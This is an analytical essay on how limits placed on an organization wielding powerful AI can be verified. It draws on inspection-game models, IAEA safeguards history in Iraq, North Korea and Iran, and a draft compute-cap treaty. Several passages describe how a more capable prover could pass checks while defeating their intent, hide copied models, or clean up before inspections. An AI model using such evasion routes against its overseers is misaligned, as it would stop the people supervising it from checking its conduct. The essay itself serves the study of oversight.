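# Why limits on an organization with powerful AI still have to be checked

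## What a structural limit is and why it does not confirm itself

A structural limit is a standing restriction on what an organization can do, as opposed to a review of the decisions it makes. For example, a rule that a bank may lend only a fixed multiple of its capital is a structural limit. A regulator can enforce that rule with simple arithmetic, whereas reviewing the bank's loans and objecting to the bad ones requires judging whether the borrowers will repay.

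That difference explains the appeal of structural limits for artificial intelligence (AI). An international project, agency or company may become an AI-wielding body, meaning an organization whose power rests on AI systems more capable than the people who oversee it. Its overseer, the person or institution responsible for finding out whether the body keeps to its limits, may have clearly less knowledge, skill or computing power than the body. Such an outmatched overseer has little hope of judging whether the body's overall conduct is safe, honest and within its mandate, but may still be able to tell whether the body has crossed a line.

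In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe agreements under which states pool AI resources toward a common goal. In the strictest variant, the states pursue the riskiest systems only inside one shared project. Suppose a dozen states contribute chips, money and researchers to such a project, and within a few years it runs systems that no member can match at home. Harack and colleagues rate pooling agreements as highly verifiable even today, because international institutions usually show their members enough to rule out misuse of the pooled resources. But most of the precedents had low stakes, and the weightier one they name, the European Coal and Steel Community, managed goods its members already understood. Members would find it harder to inspect a project whose systems are more advanced than any of their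 own.

The members could set a resource cap, a ceiling on the project's compute (processing capacity used for AI), stated as a number of chips or as a number of FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to measure the size of a training run. They could split authority, so that the directors cannot start a large run until a second body, with different staff and funders, has agreed. They could bar an activity, for example by letting the project run finished models (inference) but not create or change them (training). Or they could isolate the project's systems on machines with no path to any outside network.

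These limits differ in what counts as a breach. An organization breaches a cap by exceeding a set quantity. It breaches split authority by acting without the consent of both bodies, which is easy to spot on paper, though the second body adds no protection if both fail together. A ban on an activity depends on a definition, and somebody has to decide whether a given computation counts as training. Isolation fails if a single connection is overlooked. All of these limits are appealing because each might work as a tripwire, meaning a narrow condition fixed in advance whose breach an overseer can recognize without judging the organization's aims or reasoning.

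People tend to confuse three questions about such limits: whether the limit holds, whether anyone knows that it holds, and whether it still serves the purpose for which the members wrote it. Suppose a project is capped at 100,000 chips. It may own only 90,000 and so comply, while no member can tell whether it has 90,000 or 150,000. Or the members may count every chip correctly, but the cap no longer serves its purpose because better training methods let the project do with 90,000 chips what used to take a million. Harack and colleagues assume throughout their study that algorithms may improve that quickly. A project can also defeat a rule's purpose deliberately. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that if the prover (the party that has to show it kept the rules) knows the tests of the verifier (the party that checks) in detail, it can produce computations that pass those tests but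 defeat their intent.

The verification gap is the difference between what an overseer must know to be confident of compliance and what it can find out. This gap can do harm even when the limit holds. States often accept a restriction only because others do, so a member that cannot confirm the cap is holding has much the same reason to start a secret program as one that knows the cap has failed.

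### Parchment barriers

The argument that limits need watching predates computers. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that it was not enough to mark the boundaries between the branches of government precisely in a constitution and then trust to "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Part of his evidence came from Pennsylvania's council of censors, which the state's constitution provided for to inquire whether the legislature and executive had kept within their powers. The council sat in 1783 and 1784, compared the proceedings of both branches with the constitution, and found flagrant violations. The legislature had passed a great number of laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed, and taken cases away from the courts. Both sides in the council accepted most of the facts.

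Some of those findings, such as whether a bill had gone to the printer, took almost no judgment. Others, such as the finding that the legislature had assumed powers nobody delegated to it, required reading the whole constitution. Madison argued that the legislature's powers were so wide and so hard to bound that it could mask its encroachments "under complicated and indirect measures". The executive's powers were narrower and the courts' were more clearly defined, so a usurpation by either would be obvious at once. His argument is an early case for tripwires, but Pennsylvania was an exception, because its executive had also broken the constitution frequently. Madison attributed this to the war, to the wishes of the legislature, and to an executive with so many members that none of them felt responsible.

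He also quoted Thomas Jefferson on Virginia, where judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also for their jobs. Jefferson expected no opposition from them. An overseer that relies on the project for its budget, or for the data it inspects, is in about the same position as Virginia's judges.

People who see a breach may still fail to act on it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, and argues that limits on a government last only if respecting them is in the officials' own interest. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, reduces the setting to one sovereign and two citizens. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, explain the logic of this line of work. A ruler can crush any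 one group that rebels, but not enough groups rebelling together. Each group will therefore act only if it expects the others to act, and the ruler keeps his promise only if he expects them all to. The limits therefore have to be clear and public enough that every group sees a breach and knows that the others see it. King John disregarded the Magna Carta of 1215 within 90 days. Leeson and Suarez argue that the reissued charter, which culminated in the version of 1225, met the conditions that the original had failed. This is a single case, and they offer their account as one way to look at a complicated history. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally for a similar requirement, that when ordinary people do the punishing, they need a shared scheme for deciding what deserves it.

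The joint project's cap would be self-enforcing if the directors stayed under it because they knew the members would respond to a breach by withdrawing their chips and staff together. That threat is empty if nobody sees the breach, and little stronger if only one member sees it. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that learns of a violation through its spies keeps quiet because speaking up would expose how it found out.

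*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* offers a rival account, in which outside monitoring matters less. It observes that constitutional rules often have no effect on the rule of law, and proposes that the need for administrators to carry out policy has constrained rulers. Administrators hardly need an inspector to tell them that a rule is about to be broken, because they are the ones ordered to break it. This is probably a real safeguard for most organizations. It looks weaker for one whose AI systems can do the administrators' work, and Harack and colleagues expect automation to take over more and more of the human labor behind AI itself. They also warn that a party that has to prove its compliance and has much at stake can employ only loyal people, or keep those who know something away from interviewers.

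The best counterexample to this is a physical limit. A project with no AI chips cannot train a large model, whatever its directors intend and whether or not anyone is looking. Nobody has to coordinate a rebellion to stop it, so the limit may hold unaided. But a member that has given up its own program because of the limit still has to find out whether the chips are absent, and Harack and colleagues list several ways to be wrong about that. A state might make chips in secret, in which case a tally of known chips would be misleading. The strongest consumer graphics processors are also nearly as capable as the specialized hardware. Secret production is harder, though, because a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines needed for cutting-edge chips, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, dominates their manufacture, and the money and engineers a country puts into known production are not available for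 a hidden plant. A physical limit makes the overseer's task much easier, because counting objects is easier than judging intentions, but the overseer still has to check. A project that owns no chips can also rent time on somebody else's.

### What being outmatched costs

The inspection game gives an exact answer, for a simple case, to how good an overseer has to be. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is adhering to a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that the party may have an interest in violating.

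Let the project gain *g* from a violation that the overseer misses and lose *L* from one that the overseer catches, and let compliance be worth zero. The overseer inspects with probability *q*. An inspection that meets a violation exposes it with probability *d*. The chance of exposure is then *qd*, and a violation is worth

(1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdL*

to the project. This falls to zero, and violation stops paying, at

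*q* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)).

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the same expression, in other letters, as the rate of inspection in equilibrium.

Suppose *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, so that the loss from getting caught is nine times the gain from getting away with a violation. An overseer who recognizes half of the violations it inspects (*d* = 0.5) must inspect one occasion in five (*q* = 0.2) to deter cheating. An overseer who recognizes one in twenty (*d* = 0.05) would need *q* = 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if that overseer inspected every occasion, the project would still do better by cheating.

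The threshold is *d* = *g*/(*g* + *L*), which is 0.1 here. Kolokoltsov and colleagues call a game a conventional inspection game only if *d* exceeds this value. Below it, the violator violates every time, though the inspector may still inspect to collect the occasional fine if inspections are cheap.

An overseer can raise *q* by spending money and hiring staff. Raising *d* requires understanding what the body is doing, which an outmatched overseer lacks. A heavier penalty could compensate in principle, but at *d* = 0.05 the loss would have to reach 19 for even constant inspection to deter a violation, and someone would have to be able to impose that loss on a body that may by then be stronger than its members. A larger gain also makes deterrence harder. If a violation promises a decisive advantage, so that *g* is 9 and *L* is 1, the overseer must recognize nine violations in ten.

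*d* is not constant either, because the violator picks the method of violation and will pick one the inspector is bad at noticing. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir handled this by having the inspector set an acceptable rate of false alarms, then choose the test with the smallest chance of missing the violation that is hardest for it to detect. An inspector who accepts more false alarms will miss fewer violations. An overseer that cannot tell guilty from innocent can raise *d* only by raising the alarm more often, which also means accusing an honest project more often.

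The overseer's incentives are also a problem. If the project always complied, inspecting would waste money, so the overseer would stop, and the project could then gain by cheating again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. In the simplest version of this model, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out, the rate of violation depends only on the overseer's costs and rewards, and the rate of inspection depends only on the project's gain from cheating and the penalty for it. Stiffer penalties then lead to fewer inspections and the same rate of violation.

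A treaty can fix this by committing the inspector in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods against an opponent who can count the visits. With two periods, one inspection and a penalty as large as the prize, the best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise in the second. If the inspector publicly commits to its random schedule, an idea that goes back to Michael Maschler in 1966, the other party obeys the law as long as inspections remain. The schedule does not depend on whether an earlier violation went undetected, so the inspector doesn't need to know. This is encouraging for narrow checks, but von Stengel explicitly assumes that an inspection that coincides with a violation always catches it, which means *d* is 1 in the notation above.

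### Rules on computation, and the trouble with negatives

People disagree about whether AI can allow a high *d*. Harack and colleagues think it can. They treat the central problem as showing that computations followed stated rules, and they deliberately leave aside agreements about beliefs or intentions, which no one can verify. Most of the appeal of their approach comes from this narrower scope, because a verifier can check which code ran on which data, and whether the rules allowed it, without having to work out what a state intends.

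In the scheme Harack and colleagues favor, the prover's machines emit cryptographic commitments as they work. These are short strings that pin down a piece of data without revealing it. The prover later brings the data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected, where the commitments show that it is the original data. The verifier's tests then run on it there, and only the results come out, so the prover's data and the verifier's tests both stay secret. Harack and colleagues argue that cryptographic claims can be at least as reliable in practice as physical ones, and that AI is far easier to verify than cyber weapons because the most powerful systems need enormous, visible infrastructure. They think nobody could verify rules on data-center computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. In 2026 Harack described such verification as "possible,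 but it is not trivial". He would not rely on present-day confidential computing, the chip feature that keeps data private while a program runs on it, against a determined great power.

On the opposing view, the verification gap reappears elsewhere. Harack and colleagues count a 2023 article by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe among works that found AI verification politically infeasible, and reply that those works did not examine privacy-preserving technology. That is a fair answer to concerns about secrecy, but it helps less when the overseer is outmatched. In the Oxford study, states check each other, and its possible answer to who watches the watchers is mutual checking "among a set of competent actors". Someone has to review the code, inspect the hardware and write tests that capture what the members fear. If the prover is much better at all of this than the verifier, the cryptography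 still guarantees that the agreed test ran on the true data, but not that the test was a good one.

The gap can also reappear outside the machines under inspection. A rule such as "no training beyond the approved runs" covers everything the project did, but inspectors are shown only the approved runs. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by using it, much as the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one, but no single demonstration proves that a capability is absent. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. One counterexample anywhere would refute a claim of absence, so confidence in that claim requires some knowledge of every place where a counterexample might be. Arms inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. They can test correctness by going to the declared site,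 but they have no such site to visit when testing completeness, a difficulty familiar from nuclear inspections.

Practitioners narrow the problem by checking the concrete claims in declarations and using satellites and intelligence to look separately for omissions. They also make use of the limited supply of a key input, because the more of it an overseer can account for, the less remains for hidden work. The remainder can still be large. If the project declares 100,000 chips and the overseer accounts for 97 percent of a year's use, the missing 3 percent equals 36,000 chips running for a month. The largest models of 2025 took tens of thousands of chips to create. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread a training run over many data centers with little loss, so the missing work need not have happened in one place.

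Spreading a run out gives the overseer more chances to catch it. If the project cuts a forbidden run into a thousand small jobs and the overseer examines one job in a hundred at random, the chance that it never draws a piece of the run is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. This is why Harack and colleagues think that random testing of small workloads would be enough to catch a major evasion. But the figure holds only if the overseer can recognize a piece of the run. They say themselves that it is very hard to classify workloads from data about hardware use, even when nobody is hiding anything. Tests on the true code and data should do better. But a disguise that works on one job will probably work on the other 999, and examining every job would then catch no more than examining ten. The sample also can only include jobs on machines that the overseer knows about.

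## Nuclear inspections in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, probably has more practice than any other institution at checking whether declarations are correct and complete. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The inspectors try to establish whether any material that could go into a bomb has left peaceful use, not whether the government wants a bomb.

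A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 5 percent for most power stations and about 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a bomb maker has to separate it chemically before using it. Because both materials are difficult to produce and can be weighed easily, the agency can organize much of its work around measuring amounts of them.

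### Counting material

A state starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and then sends regular accounts. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. For each plant and period they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The result would be zero if measurements were perfect and no material were stolen or lost, but real measurements have errors. Suppose a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent. The error could be as large as 8 kilograms, so a theft of that size could be mistaken for it. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this among the known ways to conceal a diversion, along with falsified records, dummy fuel elements, and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection.

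Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements around it. If both are intact, inspectors can conclude that the material they measured last time is still there, without measuring it all again. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge."

The agency also had to decide how much missing material matters. It uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. For less enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

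The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds would take one to three weeks, material in irradiated fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Detecting a diversion does little good once the bomb is built, so an earlier edition of the glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, set the rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times.

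Together these figures set a good threshold for raising an alarm. The agency's older inspection criteria, written between 1988 and 1995, did not consider a state's record and assumed that any state might have a hidden workshop for turning diverted material into a weapon. The checks could still fail to detect a problem. In one IAEA example, inspectors examine fresh fuel thoroughly enough to have a 50 percent chance of detecting a gross defect, which corresponds to *d* = 0.5 in the inspection game.

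### Iraq and the search for undeclared material

Before 1991, inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, counted the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and found it there. In other buildings at the center, Iraqi scientists were working on electromagnetic isotope separation, an enrichment method that uses large magnets to bend beams of uranium ions so that the lighter isotope lands in its own collector. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as wasteful, so few analysts were looking for it. Iraq was also building production plants elsewhere.

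The inspectors went only to the places Iraq had declared, which did not include the buildings used for its secret nuclear programme. The programme was discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers as a condition of the ceasefire. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

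The count of declared fuel had been right, but it gave almost no evidence of whether Iraq was building a bomb. In 1990 Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the same fuel that the inspectors were counting, but the war interrupted the work. If it had continued, the inspectors could have discovered the diversion too late, because they visited about every six months and irradiated fuel could be converted for use in a bomb in one to three months.

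The agency's legal mandate had always been broader than the checks it carried out. Its standard agreement with NPT members, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. After the discoveries of the early 1990s, the agency began a reform in 1993, called Programme 93+2, to get better at checking that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Its existing powers covered some of the new measures, but others needed new consent from governments and led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its activities, including its uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places.

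With the protocol in force, the agency can try to draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that *all* nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999, for a single state. Its staff evaluate all the relevant information they have for any sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared material anywhere in the country. They can draw the conclusion if they find nothing that the agency judges to be a concern. In a study of safeguards culture, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) found that the changes after 1991 altered the inspectors' "verification philosophy" as well as their activities.

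The IAEA maintains that its approach is some distance from judging a state's overall conduct. Its analysts map the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, and the agency says this involves no judgment about whether the state intends to take any of them. The six factors it uses to tailor inspections to a country are also supposed to be objective. But one of them is how well the state cooperates, for example whether it submits reports on time and makes access easy for inspectors. Assessing this requires a limited judgment of the state's conduct, and someone at the agency also has to decide when the absence of suspicious signs is good enough.

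Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion about a state, it can inspect some declared plants less intensively and accept slower detection of missing material, because a state with no hidden facilities would need longer to turn that material into a weapon. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but if the agency were wrong about the state as a whole, its checks on declared material would also be weaker. Before the reform, those checks did not depend on a judgment about the whole state.

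The agency often cannot reach the broader conclusion. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force that year, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude only that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use, the kind of assurance it had given about Iraq.

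### How samples exposed North Korea

North Korea was a much better case for narrow checking. In May 1992 it gave the agency its first declaration, which listed about 100 grams of separated plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Albright (1994) recounts in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that North Korean officials said they had separated it in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods out of the small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped smears from inside the glove boxes where technicians had handled the purified metal. The agency's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analyzed them.

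One test worked as a clock. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. If *r* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is close to

*t* = ln(1 + *r*) / 0.0485 years.

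In mid-1992, plutonium purified one year earlier would have had about 5 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241. Plutonium purified two years earlier would have had about 10, and three years earlier about 16. A single campaign in 1990 should have left traces of one age, but the agency's results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another test compared the separated plutonium with the plutonium left in the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is plutonium-240 rather than plutonium-239. Chemical separation hardly changes this mix, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically chemically. Product and waste from one batch of fuel should therefore contain the two isotopes in the same proportions. At Yongbyon the proportions differed, which implied that the North Koreans had processed other fuel rods. The agency also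 calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and so had probably yielded more plutonium.

The inspectors showed that the parts of North Korea's declaration could not all be true. To do this, they did not need to understand what North Korea wanted, or to find the missing plutonium, a witness or a second plant. The case is the best evidence in the nuclear record that an overseer can catch a false declaration with a narrow technical test.

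North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

The samples also could not show how much plutonium was missing. If North Korea had processed extra fuel from its old research reactor, it was hiding at most a few tens of grams. If it had processed more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, it could be hiding several kilograms. Estimates based on both intelligence and inspections ranged from 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but Albright warned that these might be too high because nobody wanted to be the one who underestimated. In 1994, The Independent reported, the agency's head suggested that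 the only way to learn the amount was for the regime to present the plutonium for inspection.

To settle the question, inspectors needed to see the waste. American satellite photographs showed two camouflaged sites that appeared to hold waste. At one, earth piled around a two-storey building made it look one storey high. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen no sign of a basement. When they asked to go back and take samples, North Korea refused. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, though it later suspended the withdrawal.

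On 1 April 1993 the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found separately that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This second finding is useful because it does not require proof of a violation. An overseer can report to the Security Council that it can no longer tell whether a state is complying, so a state that blocks inspections cannot avoid being reported by pointing out that nobody has caught it cheating.

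In the spring of 1994 North Korea destroyed most of the remaining evidence. The inspectors wanted a few hundred fuel rods from chosen positions in the reactor to find out whether the fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the core before they could select any, apparently with a new machine that Western intelligence had not known about. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but the agency refused because inspectors can learn little about a reactor's history from rods unless they know which part of the core the rods came from.

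### Iran's caps and the end of access

Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers was closer to the caps proposed for AI than ordinary safeguards are. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges. That amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, using no more than 5,060 centrifuges of an old design. The negotiators chose these limits so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, leaving others time to respond.

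Inspectors could check all of this directly. They weighed the stock, sampled the enrichment level, counted centrifuges, and had access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In July 2019, a year after the United States withdrew from the deal, Iran exceeded the cap on its stock, and the agency promptly confirmed it. This was a fairly easy test of detection, since Iran had announced its plans. The cap had made the breach easy to identify, but the bargain that gave Iran a reason to respect it had already broken down.

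Even with good access, the agency was more confident about declared material than about the country as a whole. In a September 2020 statement reproduced by the International Crisis Group, its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the agency continued to verify that Iran had diverted no declared material and was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Inspectors had just taken environmental samples at one of two suspect locations, after long negotiations over access.

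In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule requiring it to report new nuclear plants as soon as it decided to build them. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. They could still measure the enriched uranium at declared plants and report the size of the stock quite precisely, but they knew less and less about how many centrifuges Iran had or where it might use them. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations.

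Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report dated 4 June, gives the last figures the agency could vouch for. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost fifty times the 2015 cap, of which 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this more highly enriched uranium and calculated the other 8 from operating records. At 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

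Inspectors have regained only part of their access. By November 2025 they had returned to many of the plants that the bombing had missed, Grossi told the Board (IAEA 2025). Iran then cancelled the arrangement that allowed those visits, and new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped the work again. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. In satellite images, it has seen vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it cannot tell what the vehicles carried.

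Iran's fourth enrichment plant shows how little inspectors can learn from a declaration alone. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran had kept to the reporting rule it dropped in 2021, the inspectors would probably have had design plans well before the war.

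In its latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, the agency had not verified Iran's stock of enriched uranium and wrote that the lack of information "needs to be rectified with the utmost urgency". Its own guidelines call for monthly checks on such material (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post quoted Grossi as telling the Board in September that more than a year had passed since the agency lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's declared low- and high-enriched uranium. On 18 November, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported Grossi as saying that the agency does not know where the material is and that Tehran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider deal. At the Board meeting the next day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections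 resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iran has obvious reasons to want less scrutiny, but other states have bombed its plants twice, and it may sincerely fear that inspectors' notes will be used to choose targets. Even a narrow check requires the inspected party to let inspectors in, and that decision depends on much more than the check itself.

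Suppose the inspectors return and find only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms of the most enriched uranium. The missing 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. The bombing may have buried or scattered it, or somebody may have driven it away. Inspectors could dig and take samples, but they would probably also have to decide whether to believe Iran's account of what happened, which is the kind of judgment that counting the uranium was meant to avoid.

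### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like nuclear inspectors, those checking an agreement to limit AI would have to deal with both declared and undeclared activity. They could count chips much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts fuel rods. The agreement would also need an equivalent of the IAEA Board's finding that the agency is unable to verify compliance, so that a project that shuts out its overseers faces a response before anyone has proved a breach.

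Physical evidence is much weaker for AI. A smear of plutonium can reveal the material's history years later, but a chip used in a forbidden training run last year looks much the same as one used to forecast the weather. Logs can fill the gap only if somebody arranged beforehand for the machines to keep logs that the owner cannot alter. Material accounting also relies on the fact that a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places. If a project copies a finished model to a hidden site, the original stays where it was, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

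Peaceful and dangerous uses are easier to tell apart for uranium than for AI. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a weapon, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level to distinguish fuel at 4.5 percent from material at 60 percent, which has little civilian use. No comparable measurement of a computation distinguishes a useful model from a dangerous one. The total number of operations is a rough substitute, and a general-purpose model may be both useful and dangerous.

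The agency also benefits from working with quantities that hardly change. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and decades-old designs, so a limit of 8 kilograms can stay in force for a generation, whereas a cap on computation would need revising as training methods improve. Converting nuclear material for use in a bomb takes weeks or months, which allows for monthly visits, but someone could copy a model out of a data center within a few hours.

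Perhaps the biggest difference is which side knows more. The IAEA has often lacked access but seldom expertise. Its analysts understood plutonium at least as well as the people at Yongbyon did, and the North Korean technicians who let inspectors swab the glove boxes in 1992 probably did not foresee what a trace of americium would reveal. An organization with powerful AI would be more likely than its overseer to know what a sample could show, and could clean up before the inspectors arrived.

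## A treaty cap on training compute and the research ban added to protect it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has published a complete draft treaty built around a cap on training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop everyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely. They admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and they call their numbers best guesses. The draft is still specific enough to show what an inspector would have to do.

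The United States and China would lead the coalition and together form an Executive Council, which would act only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

Earlier proposals used a similar cap to protect a joint project. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Bilge proposed that only a joint laboratory should develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil proposed a multinational consortium for models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a cap would keep outsiders from competing with the project, but it would give members no information about what the project does above the cap. The MIRI draft has no privileged project, so the same cap would apply to every signatory.

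### Three thresholds and a register of chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the model is trained. They instead limit the number of operations used in training, because an inspector can measure that number.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than some leading models of 2025 needed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to existing models, since no treaty could recall the copies people have downloaded. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, at the site, before it started. Runs below 10²² FLOP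 would be unrestricted.

The upper limit is a tripwire because the overseer doesn't have to determine what a developer intended. Under the draft treaty, unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Just below the limit, though, officials still have to judge what is allowed, what is worrisome, and what is safe. Inspectors have to confirm that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can halt a run if it notices "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and its director-general can exempt work on, for example, self-driving cars or medicine if it seems safe.

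The draft also requires a register of chips. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 AI chips would have to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and move them where necessary. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, which stops an owner from reporting working chips as broken and shipping them elsewhere.

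If the technical body decided that it could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This goes further than the IAEA Board's 1993 finding on North Korea, because the body's uncertainty would be enough to stop the activity. However, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could block such a finding about its own chips.

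Inspections of suspected secret sites have the same weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. The council would have two members, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence services, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. Refusing an inspection would also look bad, but the two countries most able to break the agreement could still do it.

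A proven breach could lead to sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes on data centers. That makes false alarms very dangerous, since accusing an innocent state might start a war.

### What an inspector can calculate

Much of the cap's appeal is that the basic check is a division. If a run needs *C* operations and *N* chips each perform *r* useful operations a second, the time it takes is

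*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*).

NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate for training is 40 percent of that rating, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, and 16 chips would take about five years.

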